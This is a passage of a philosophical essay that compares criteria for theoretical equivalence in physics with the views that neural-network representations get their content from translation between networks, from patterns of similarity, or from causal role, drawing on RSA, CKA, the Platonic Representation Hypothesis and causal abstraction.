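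LeBrun also uses an electrical network as an example for readers who accept only definitional equivalence. One theory assigns a voltage to each junction, and the other assigns each wire the voltage drop along it. If three junctions in a row are at 9, 5 and 2 volts, the drops along the two wires between them are 4 and 3 volts. To recover the voltages from the drops, we have to choose one junction as a reference and set its voltage.

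LeBrun calls the two theories definitionally equivalent "prior to a formalization and a proof". This is doubtful, because a definitional extension never changes the number of objects in a model, so a theory whose only objects are three junctions can't be definitionally equivalent to one whose only objects are two wires. The need for a reference junction is a problem for Morita equivalence too, because the drops alone don't determine the original voltages. For example, voltages of 10, 6 and 3 give the same drops as 9, 5 and 2. Physics has many cases like this, and philosophers turned to categorical equivalence partly to deal with them.

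### Categorical equivalence and electromagnetism

Physicists rarely write theories in first-order logic, so most physical theories have no signature in which to define anything. Glymour therefore proposed that two theories are equivalent only if we can turn each model of one into a unique model of the other, and vice versa. In physics, a model is a mathematical structure that represents one way things could be, such as a particular curved spacetime in general relativity.

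Two formulations of electromagnetism fail this test. One describes the electromagnetic field directly, and the other describes a potential, from which physicists calculate the field by taking derivatives. Adding the gradient of any smooth function to the potential, which is called a gauge transformation, leaves the field unchanged because the extra terms cancel. Many potentials therefore give the same field, so physicists can't recover a unique potential from the field alone.

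By Glymour's test, these are two different theories. But physicists use them interchangeably, and Weatherall thinks this is because they take all the potentials that give the same field to represent the same situation. So the test should require a unique result, but count potentials that give the same field as one result. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations among them, provides a way to state this.

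A category consists of objects and arrows between them. One can follow an arrow with another that starts where it ends, and every object has an identity arrow, which leads from the object to itself and changes nothing. For a physical theory, the objects are its models, and the arrows are the transformations that preserve whatever structure the models have. A functor takes the objects and arrows of one category to those of another in a way that respects how the arrows combine. Two categories are equivalent if there is a functor between them with three properties:

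- It is full: every arrow between the images of two objects is the image of some arrow between those objects.
- It is faithful: different arrows between the same two objects have different images.
- It is essentially surjective: every object in the second category is isomorphic to the image of some object in the first. Two objects are isomorphic if there are arrows between them, one in each direction, that undo each other.

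In the three-junction example, let the objects of one category be all triples of voltages, and those of the other all pairs of voltage drops. The functor subtracts neighbouring voltages. Suppose at first that both categories have only identity arrows. The triples (9, 5, 2) and (10, 6, 3) both go to the pair (4, 3). This pair has an identity arrow, but there is no arrow between the two triples to map to it, so the functor is not full.

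We now add an arrow for every change that raises or lowers all three voltages by the same amount. The only arrow from (9, 5, 2) to (10, 6, 3) adds 1 to each voltage, and the functor sends it to the identity arrow on (4, 3). The functor is now full. It is faithful, because at most one such change leads from any triple to any other, and it is essentially surjective, because every pair of drops comes from some triple. The voltages and drops are the same as before, and the only difference is that we now count a common shift as an arrow.

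The same is true of the full theory. Weatherall reports that the two formulations of electromagnetism are categorically equivalent if the arrows between potentials include gauge transformations, but not otherwise.

Weatherall also requires the functor to preserve predictions. In electromagnetism it does, because everything we can observe depends on the field alone. But an equivalence of categories doesn't guarantee this, as the jun, example shows. With only identity arrows, each category is just a collection of objects, and there are as many triples of real numbers as pairs. A random one-to-one matching between them would be an equivalence of categories, but it would pair most voltages with the wrong drops.

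### Glymour and Weatherall on Newtonian gravity

Glymour's own test case was Newton's theory of gravity. In its standard form, spacetime is flat, and masses produce a gravitational field that pulls bodies off the straight paths they would otherwise follow. The geometrised form has no gravitational field. Masses curve spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. Andrzej Trautman proved that every model of the standard theory has a unique geometrised counterpart with the same masses and motions. A geometrised model that meets certain conditions also has a standard counterpart, and usually more than one.

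The extra counterparts differ in how they divide a body's motion between inertia and gravity. For instance, a group of bodies drifts freely with no outside field in one, while a uniform field accelerates them all together in another. The bodies' motions relative to one another are the same in both.

Because the translation back is not unique, Glymour concluded that the two forms are different theories, even though they agree on every prediction. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, argues that they are equivalent, at least on one natural understanding of Newtonian gravity. On that understanding, all the standard models with the same geometrised counterpart represent the same situation, just as all potentials with the same field do. Someone who thinks there is a fact about the strength of the uniform field will still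 agree with Glymour.

The two philosophers accept the same theorem but disagree about which differences between standard models are real. *(Competing?) Formulations of Newtonian Gravitation* (Coffey, 2022) says that the conventional view among philosophers of physics is now that the two forms are equivalent, though it develops an alternative approach. We can prove mathematically what follows from a choice of arrows, but we need some other reason for the choice.

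### Whether categorical equivalence is too weak

A category can also leave out too much. Barrett and Halvorson prove that Morita equivalent theories are always categorically equivalent, but that the reverse can fail. Their example is again the pair with the light switch. Every model of either theory is a single thing with some selection of properties, and arrows exist only between models with matching selections. Both categories are therefore collections of essentially unconnected objects, and they have equally many, so any one-to-one matching makes them equivalent. The property q0 has a special role inside the models of its theory, but the arrows do not reflect that role. Andréka, Madarász and colleagues (2022), in *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups*, ask how much weaker categorical equivalence is than Morita equivalence.

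The philosopher Laurenz Hudetz has raised this worry, and Weatherall illustrates it with an extreme case. Weatherall's example replaces every model in a physical theory's category of models with a point that has no internal structure, and chooses the arrows between the points so that the two categories are equivalent. The points hardly amount to a physical theory, let alone the original one. Hudetz proposes to admit only "reconstruction functors". The model such a functor produces must be reconstructible from the model it is applied to, in much the same sense that definitional or Morita equivalence requires one theory's models to be definable from the other's.

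Weatherall thinks this combines the advantages and disadvantages of the two approaches. He adds that the extra condition may be unnecessary if the category is rich enough, because the arrows can then determine what the objects are like inside. In the category of sets and functions, for example, each function from a one-member set into a set X picks out one member of X, so we can count X's members by counting these arrows. Points with a rich enough pattern of arrows would therefore have structure. That is a fair reply to the extreme case, but it doesn't help with the light switch, which has hardly any arrows.

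Sarita Rosenstock, in a reply Weatherall also reports, argues for using categorical equivalence more narrowly. On her view, we can't use it to decide whether two theories are the same if we know nothing else about them. We should start with two theories that already interest us and a proposed relationship between them, then check whether the functor that captures this relationship is full, faithful and essentially surjective. Hudetz's points never come up, because nobody has proposed them as a theory of anything. If the functor fails one of these conditions, we can learn how the theories differ from which one it fails. The voltages without shift arrows aren't equivalent to the drops because the functor isn't full, which is a precise way of saying that the voltages have structure the drops lack. This seems the most defensible use of the criterion, but it means giving up on a purely formal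 test.

### Translating between networks

These criteria apply to neural networks only by analogy, because a network has no axioms or signature, and nothing inside it follows logically from anything else. They suggest three conditions for a translation between two networks. There should be a map from each network's activation vectors to the other's. Translating a vector into the other network and back should return the original vector. A vector and its translation should also lead to the same output.

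Networks A, B and C meet all three. A stores two numbers, a1 and a2. Similarly, B stores b1 and b2, and C stores c1 and c2.

| Translation | Map | Result for the input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | (a1 + a2, a1 − a2) | (2, 1) becomes (3, 1) |
| B to A | ((b1 + b2)/2, (b1 − b2)/2) | (3, 1) becomes (2, 1) |
| A to C | (a1 + a2, a2) | (2, 1) becomes (3, 1) |
| C to A | (c1 − c2, c2) | (3, 1) becomes (2, 1) |
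| B to C | (b1, (b1 − b2)/2) | (3, 1) becomes (3, 1) |
| C to B | (c1, c1 − 2c2) | (3, 1) becomes (3, 1) |

The outputs also match, since A's a1 + a2 is the first number in both B and C. Properties of the input have counterparts too, much as one theory's predicates have definitions in the other. The property that x1 is greater than x2 corresponds to a first number greater than the second in A, a positive second number in B, and a first number more than twice the second in C.

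This helps with a difficulty for the behavioural view. B and C both store (3, 1) for the input (2, 1), although the 1 has a different meaning in each. The translation from B to C maps (3, 1) to itself, but it maps B's (3, −1), for the input (1, 2), to C's (3, 2). It matches vectors by what they encode, so the agreement at (3, 1) is a coincidence.

The translation view can also assign different content to networks that behave alike. Let D be a network that stores only x1 + x2 and outputs it. We can translate from A to D by adding, and the two networks' outputs agree on every input. But D stores 3 for both (2, 1) and (1, 2), so no map can recover A's vectors from what D stores.

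A defender of the behavioural view could borrow Weatherall's reply to Glymour. A's output stays the same if we add some amount to its first number and subtract the same amount from its second. If we count such changes as arrows, like gauge transformations, then A and D are equivalent for the same reason that the voltages and the drops are. But these changes do affect what a probe would read from A and how A would respond to further training. Whether the changes matter depends on which of these effects we care about, and we can't settle that with category theory.

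Definitional, Morita and categorical equivalence either hold or don't, but translations between real networks are only approximate. When researchers fit one map from the first network to the second and another map back, both can be fairly accurate without reversing each other, so researchers need to test separately whether applying both maps in turn recovers the original activations. McCann's rotation between Pythia models is reversible by construction, but it made the models' activation vectors match only approximately.

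The analogy is weakest on what counts as a translation. First-order logic specifies which formulas can serve as definitions, but there is no comparable rule for which functions can serve as maps between networks. If any function is allowed, the first two demands rule out almost nothing. Any two layers that give every input its own vector meet them, because we can trace a vector in one network back to its input and look up the other network's vector for that input. This problem closely resembles Hudetz's worry about structureless points.

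Even a strict limit on the maps would not separate A from A*, which has the same weights as A but learned from prices rather than temperatures. The translation between them changes no numbers, and all three demands hold. This is a small version of the objection that the philosophers Lawrence Sklar and Kevin Coffey raise against purely formal criteria for theories.

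## The view that content lies in the pattern of similarities

The similarity view compares two networks by giving both the same inputs, measuring how close together each network places them, and comparing the two patterns. Unlike a translation between the networks, this doesn't require a map from one network's activation vectors to the other's, and there is no agreed rule for which maps to allow. Suppose one network puts "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", and another network does the same with these and many other words. On the similarity view, their vectors for "dog" then have the same content, even if one vector has three entries and the other three thousand.

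### Concepts as positions in a space

Philosophers call this view state-space semantics, and its best-known defender is Paul Churchland. In *Neurosemantics* (2007), he takes concepts to be points, regions or trajectories in the space of a brain's possible patterns of activity. In one of his illustrations, every face has a position in a space with three axes, for properties such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. He thought the space that people use for faces probably has at least twenty axes.

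Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list findings about human cognition that fit this view. People largely agree on which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

But no two brains have the same neurons and connections, so no two people have quite the same space. It isn't obvious what it would mean for your concept of a dog and mine to have the same position, or even similar ones. Fodor and Lepore, after several years of debate with Churchland, argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had not defined similarity of meaning, and that it would be of little use even if we could define it.

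### Whether similarity can replace sameness

A theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. Suppose we know only that a speaker's word "dead" is similar in meaning to ours. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so the speaker's word might apply to that too, and their sentence "Nixon is dead" could be true while Nixon was still alive.

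Explanations of behaviour have the same problem. If Marilyn wants a diamond and believes a certain shop sells diamonds, we expect her to go there. If she believes it sells something similar to diamonds, she may well stay at home. Fodor and Lepore trace both problems to the fact that similar things, unlike identical ones, are alike only in some respect, and it can matter which one.

Defenders of similarity can reply that they never wanted a theory of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them reject many of the assumptions behind standard theories of meaning and hope to build an alternative. That reply seems fair for someone who only wants to know how alike two networks are, but it is inadequate for the agent whose goal is to make diamonds. If its concept of diamond were merely similar to ours, the agent might make cubic zirconia instead.

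### Where the axes get their content

The other objection is that a position in the space represents something about a face only if the axes already have content. If we replace the axis for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, closeness in the space no longer predicts which faces look alike. The axes can't get their content from positions in the same space. If "dog" gets its meaning from its place on an axis for animals, that axis can't get its meaning from its relation to "dog". We could give the axes positions in a further space, but then we would have to explain how the axes of that space get their content.

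Churchland responded that the axes get their content from causal connections with the world. Fodor and Lepore object that if an axis represents redness because red things affect it, then the concept of a dog could likewise represent dogs because dogs affect it. The concept's position in the space would then not be needed to explain what it represents.

They also ask how to compare two spaces with different axes. Suppose you and I agree about Nebraska, except that you know how far it is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis that mine lacks. We can't tell from the geometry alone how much this difference affects whether our concepts of Nebraska are similar.

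### Networks that sort colours

Laakso and Cottrell argue that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own spaces. We don't need to know what the axes mean, or even how many there are, to compare them. We can measure every distance in one network and the corresponding distances in the other, then correlate the two lists. Moving, rotating, reflecting or enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation.

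They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of the light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways to imitate species with different senses:

- The "real" encoding gave twelve measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote the same twelve measurements as 96 zeros and ones.
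- The "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units as a smooth bump.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. This still carried some information about colour, because the list started with all the reds, followed by all the yellows, and so on.

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units. The correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87, and those across the real, binary and gaussian encodings were above 0.8. The real and gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so agreement between those networks isn't surprising. The binary inputs are a better test, since their correlation with the other two was only about 0.6.

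In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used networks with three to ten hidden units. The average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934, while the correlation between their hidden layers and the inputs was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the hidden layers weren't just copying the inputs. But when they compared networks trained on the real encoding with those trained on the sequential one, the correlation was only about 0.3. They think shorter training is the most likely reason. Even so, this result doesn't fit their conclusion that the method works regardless of how the inputs are encoded.

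All the networks learned the same five categories, which must explain some of the agreement. It can't explain all of it, because networks can give identical outputs with different distances between their internal representations. Braun and colleagues' network, for example, gave the right answers even though its hidden vectors were arranged in the shape of an elephant. So the experiment is some evidence about what training tends to produce.

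Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, because the axes of the spaces that Laakso and Cottrell measured are neurons, or units of a network, while the axes of Churchland's space of concepts are properties such as the width of a nose. Similar distances may show that two brains are in similar states, but we would need a further argument that these states have similar content.

*Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) argues that content belongs to clusters of nearby points in the hidden layer's activation space, not to single units. Networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters. What a cluster represents depends on which properties of the samples are relevant to the network giving the right output. Distances between points are therefore used to identify the clusters, but they are not part of what the clusters mean.

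According to Shea, if two networks learn the same task from the same samples, matching distances are enough for matching content. They aren't necessary, since two networks could each have a cluster for red and a cluster for blue but place them at different distances. Not requiring matching distances also helps with an objection by the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a deep problem. You and I know different things about our grandmothers, so our concepts of a grandmother will have different neighbours, although we both mean grandmothers. Shea can allow this, but only by giving up the idea that a concept's position is its content.

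### How researchers compute similarity today

Laakso and Cottrell's method is close to what neuroscientists now call representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it for comparing brain recordings with computer models, where nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. Let u(i) be one network's activation vector for input i, and v(i) the other's. The dissimilarity matrix of the first network is a table of the distances between all pairs of its vectors:

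D(i, j) = ‖u(i) − u(j)‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. The second network has a table of its own, and the score is the correlation between the entries of the two tables.

Four inputs are enough to do this for networks A, B and C. A stores (x1, x2), B stores (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and C stores (x1 + x2, x2).

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
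| (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2 | 2.24 |

The distance between any two inputs in B is √2 times their distance in A. If the inputs differ by d1 in the first number and d2 in the second, their squared distance is d1² + d2² in A and (d1 + d2)² + (d1 − d2)² = 2(d1² + d2²) in B. The four vectors form a square in A and a larger, tilted square in B, so the correlation between A and B is 1. In C they form a slanted parallelogram, and the correlation with A is 0.44.

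The similarity view therefore separates C from A and B, although all three can be translated into one another without loss. This separation probably does not reflect a difference in content. Suppose B stored (x1 − x2)/2 instead of x1 − x2. It would hold the same information and give the same outputs, since nothing later in the network uses that number. But the distance between (2, 1) and (1, 2) would fall to 1 while the distance between (1, 1) and (2, 2) stayed at 2, so B would no longer match A.

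In machine learning, the de facto standard is a different measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. It starts from dot products instead of distances. We subtract the average vector from each network's vectors, then let K(i, j) = u(i) · u(j) and L(i, j) = v(i) · v(j). The score is

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if the two tables of dot products are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For A and B it is 1, and for A and C it is 0.80.

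Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) ignores the size of the distances. For each input we list the k inputs closest to it in each network, then count how many are on both lists:

mKNN = the average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k,

where N(i) is the list from the first network, M(i) is the list from the second, and |N(i) ∩ M(i)| is the number of inputs they share. With k = 2, A and C score 0.75.

The similarity between C and A is 0.44, 0.80 or 0.75, depending on the measure. These numbers mean little until we know what unrelated networks would score. With only four inputs, two random lists of two neighbours overlap by two thirds on average, so 0.75 is barely better than chance.

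A high score can also be an accident of the chosen inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, constructed two systems that process two-dimensional points in provably different ways. In one, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as measured from the origin. When the points stood for birds and bicycles, distances and angles happened to be correlated, so the systems' similarity patterns were highly correlated too. With dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation between the systems' patterns was low. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't identify a system's representations with its pattern of similarities, because most psychologists and neuroscientists understand a representation as a relation to something in the world.

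### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and it covers networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. As part of their evidence, they gave images to vision models and the captions of those images to language models. Better language models had patterns of similarities closer to those of the vision models. One possible explanation is that people made both the images and the captions.

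Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that much of this trend can arise without any convergence, because bigger networks get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is that their vectors have more entries, and when unrelated networks with many entries are tested on few inputs, some entries will correlate by chance. For independent random entries, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of entries and n the number of inputs. In this literature n is typically 1,024, and d can be eight times as large. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, so it doesn't depend on d. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.01.

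The number of layers also affects the reported similarity. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 scores, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. By chance alone, the highest of 1,600 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, so that any real relationship disappears, and compute the highest score over all pairs of layers again. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time. A raw score s then becomes

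(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below the threshold. For instance, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors fits another after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, with little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 still shows some trend, but a much weaker one than the trend that made the original hypothesis seem striking.

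### Shared neighbours and exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion fails to separate two differences between CKA and mKNN. CKA uses all pairs of inputs, while mKNN uses only close ones. CKA also depends on how similar two inputs are, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain the results.

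Separating them required a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores the size of the distances. The chosen measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees.

They also made stricter versions of both measures, in which a shared link or neighbour counts fully only if its length is the same in both networks. After putting the two networks' distances on a common scale, they give each shared pair the weight

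exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks. This τ is a different quantity from Gröger and colleagues' threshold, and it sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

On the same benchmark of 1,024 captioned images, again with 204 pairs of models, every pair scored above chance on both neighbours and trees. Both scores generally rose with model size. Requiring the distances to agree lowered both scores at almost the same rate. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average.

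| Tolerance τ | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because a smaller τ lowers the weight of any mismatch. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues found the same pattern with videos and text, and with another distance measure. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole arrangement, but much less on the exact distances between them.

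The claim about the whole arrangement is weaker than it sounds. Unless there are ties, a minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This is probably one reason the two scores were so closely related across the 204 pairs (rank correlation 0.968). The tree leaves out most pairs of distant inputs, so it can't show whether the networks agree on which inputs are farthest apart.

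It is also hard to say how badly the distances disagree. The figure of 39 per cent for τ = 0.1 is about what we would get if every shared pair differed in length by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent difference would be small if some neighbours were twice as far away as others, but large if all neighbours were at nearly the same distance. The language models in these experiments also came out in 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in much more capable ones.

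These results are mixed for the similarity view. If the same content requires the same distances, as Laakso and Cottrell proposed, then a vision model and a language model rarely have the same content. If it requires only many of the same neighbours, the models share more content as they improve.

### Newman's objection

Philosophers of science have discussed a more basic problem with defining things by their pattern of relations. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of reality (Culcu 2025, *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*). The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that, if so, we would know almost nothing.

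Suppose we learn that there are five things related to one another in the same way as a grandmother, her two children and her two grandchildren. We can take any five stones, call one the grandmother, two the children and two the grandchildren, and define a relation that holds between two stones exactly when the corresponding people are parent and child. The stones now have the same structure as the family, so all we have learned is that there are at least five things. Russell conceded this point. The usual way to avoid it is to specify the relation, such as actually being someone's parent, but then we know more than structure.

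The same argument works for activation vectors if any relation among them counts. If two layers each give every input its own vector, then for any relation in one layer we can define a matching relation in the other. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this by specifying the relation as ordinary straight-line distance. But they need a reason for choosing it, since halving an unused number in B changes the distances without changing what the network does. They could point out that training tends to produce similar distances, at least in their colour networks. That is a good reason to measure distance, but it doesn't show that distance gives the vectors their content.

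Naming the relation inside the network doesn't connect it to the world, either. A and A* store the same numbers, so all their distances match, but A learned from temperatures and A* from prices. Churchland seems to have seen this. In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes, Churchland bases a point's content on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment, so content is no longer just a pattern of similarities.

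### Symmetric patterns and matching without pairs

All the measures above also require knowing which vectors in the two networks correspond. Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each vector, and the tests of the Platonic hypothesis used captions that people had already paired with images. If similarities alone determine content, we should be able to match the vectors without these pairings.

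This fails when the pattern is symmetric. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, we can rotate the circle by one day, so that Monday takes Tuesday's place, and every distance stays the same. Seven rotations preserve the distances, counting the one that changes nothing, and so do seven reflections, which make the week run backwards. So we could match two unlabelled circles in fourteen equally good ways, only one of which would match all seven days correctly. A arranges the four inputs in the table in a square, which we can match with itself in eight ways, and C arranges them in a parallelogram, which we can match with itself in two.

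Whether this is a problem in practice depends on how symmetric real representations are. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) tested this with text encoders, networks that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without seeing any passage encoded by both. It maps both encoders' vectors into a shared space and back out, and it is trained towards three goals: another network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from the target encoder's own, a vector translated there and back should return to where it started, and translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

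In the best cases, the cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For some pairs of encoders, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake.

This is strong evidence that the similarities among ordinary passages of text are irregular enough to show which vector is which, at least for these encoders. It doesn't conflict with the poor agreement on distances between vision and language models, because these encoders all process text and the maps can stretch the space. It also doesn't rule out symmetries in small parts of the space. A rotated week would meet all three goals if each day were equally common and had the same relations to everything else. But people write about Fridays and Mondays differently, which can break the symmetry.

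In each test, both encoders also received passages from the same collection of text. If one had received only weather reports and the other only stock prices, a good fit between the two sets of vectors would not have shown that the vectors were about the same things. Jha and colleagues confirmed that their translations were right by running both encoders on the same passages afterwards.

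## The view that content lies in the role played in the computation

On the role view, a pattern of activity gets its content from what produces it and what it causes, so halving the unused number in network B makes no difference to content, even though on the similarity view it can stop B from matching network A.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo that helps to show the appeal of this view. A bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck would be misleading, since a scarlet target would have had the same effect. A role theorist can similarly say that the bird's internal state represents red, not crimson, because any shade of red produces that state and it leads to pecking whatever the shade.

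*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes each variable in a computation as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the result. Probes and similarity measures test only the input side.

The role view also differs from the behavioural view, since two networks can give the same outputs by different steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal ones. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical means by which it runs that algorithm. On the role view, whether two representations have the same content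 depends on the algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes "the same role" precise. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any algorithm can take this form. A network can too, with its units as the variables. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

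To compare a network with an algorithm, we first need an alignment. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, and a map from the activity of that group to the values of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm. L is the network, H is the algorithm, Solve gives the values that all the variables end up with, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

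Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity of a group of units. Then they run it on another input, the base, but replace that group's activity with the recorded activity. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the algorithm's output with the network's. The proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the base and the source are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the test reduces to comparing ordinary outputs.

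Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task on four shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". But if we insert the source's result for the first pair into the run on the base, neither pair matches, and the answer becomes "true". A network that uses this algorithm must therefore answer "true" when its representation of the first pair's result is copied from the source run into the base run.

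Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passes every such test. They also report that a network trained on the task can pass after a suitable rotation of its hidden layer, even though inspecting its weights does not reveal the algorithm. For large language models, researchers generally aim for an approximate match.

### Swapping numbers in networks A and B

Suppose an algorithm has two variables, p = x1 and q = x2, and outputs p + q. The base input is (2, 1) and the source input is (5, 3). If we replace p with its value for the source, the algorithm outputs 5 + 1 = 6. The table shows the results of the same swap in A, which stores (x1, x2), and in B, which stores (x1 + x2, x1 − x2).

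| What we replace | Stored for the base | Stored for the source | After the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number in A | (2, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 1) | 6 |
| First number in B | (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (8, 1) | 8 |
| Second number in B | (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (3, 2) | 3 |
| Both numbers in B | (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | 8 |
| x1 in B, along a translated direction | (3, 1) | (8, 2) | (6, 4) | 6 |

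The first number in A plays the role of p, and no unit in B does. If each input is 1 or 2, there are sixteen pairs of base and source. The swap in A gives the right output for all sixteen, but each single-unit swap in B does so for only eight.

For the last row, we use the translation from B to A, which turns (3, 1) into (2, 1) and (8, 2) into (5, 3). We replace the 2 in the first pair with the 5 from the second to get (5, 1), then translate back to get (6, 4). B outputs the first number, 6, as the algorithm requires. This works for all sixteen pairs. Geiger and colleagues call this procedure a distributed interchange intervention, because the variable is spread over several units. B therefore passes the test when we intervene along the translated directions, although it fails when we intervene on individual units.

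It isn't clear that B should pass. To find x1 in B, the translation averages the two stored numbers, but B never uses the second one. Deleting it gives network D, where the swap is impossible because only the sum is left. B therefore passes only because of information that has no effect on its output. It would be more natural to say that B's hidden layer holds a sum. The unit-by-unit swaps support this, because replacing B's first number always gives the right output for an algorithm with a single variable s = x1 + x2.

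Sutter and colleagues raise a related objection with a thought experiment about grammar. One layer of a language model contains a number n that is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and the model writes "is" or "are" accordingly. We add a unit to this layer that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing weights. The unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and n is −1 for both, so the layer stores (−3, −1) for the man and (3, −1) for the woman. If we swap along the direction (1, 1), with the man as the base and the woman as the source, we add 3 to both of the man's numbers and get (0, 2). Now n is positive, so the model writes "are". The gender unit has no effect on the output, but the swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

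Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found examples in trained models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. (With unrestricted maps, any network can be matched to any algorithm.) In the grammar example, ordinary outputs would reveal the mistake, since the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. B is harder to catch, because it gives the right output for every pair of inputs, including those where the base and the source are the same.

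A role theorist can answer that the same activity must both respond to the input and affect the output, so the number that responds to gender must also be the number that affects the verb. That seems right, but a successful swap doesn't show that this condition is met. Matching interventions are therefore at best necessary for two representations to have the same role.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

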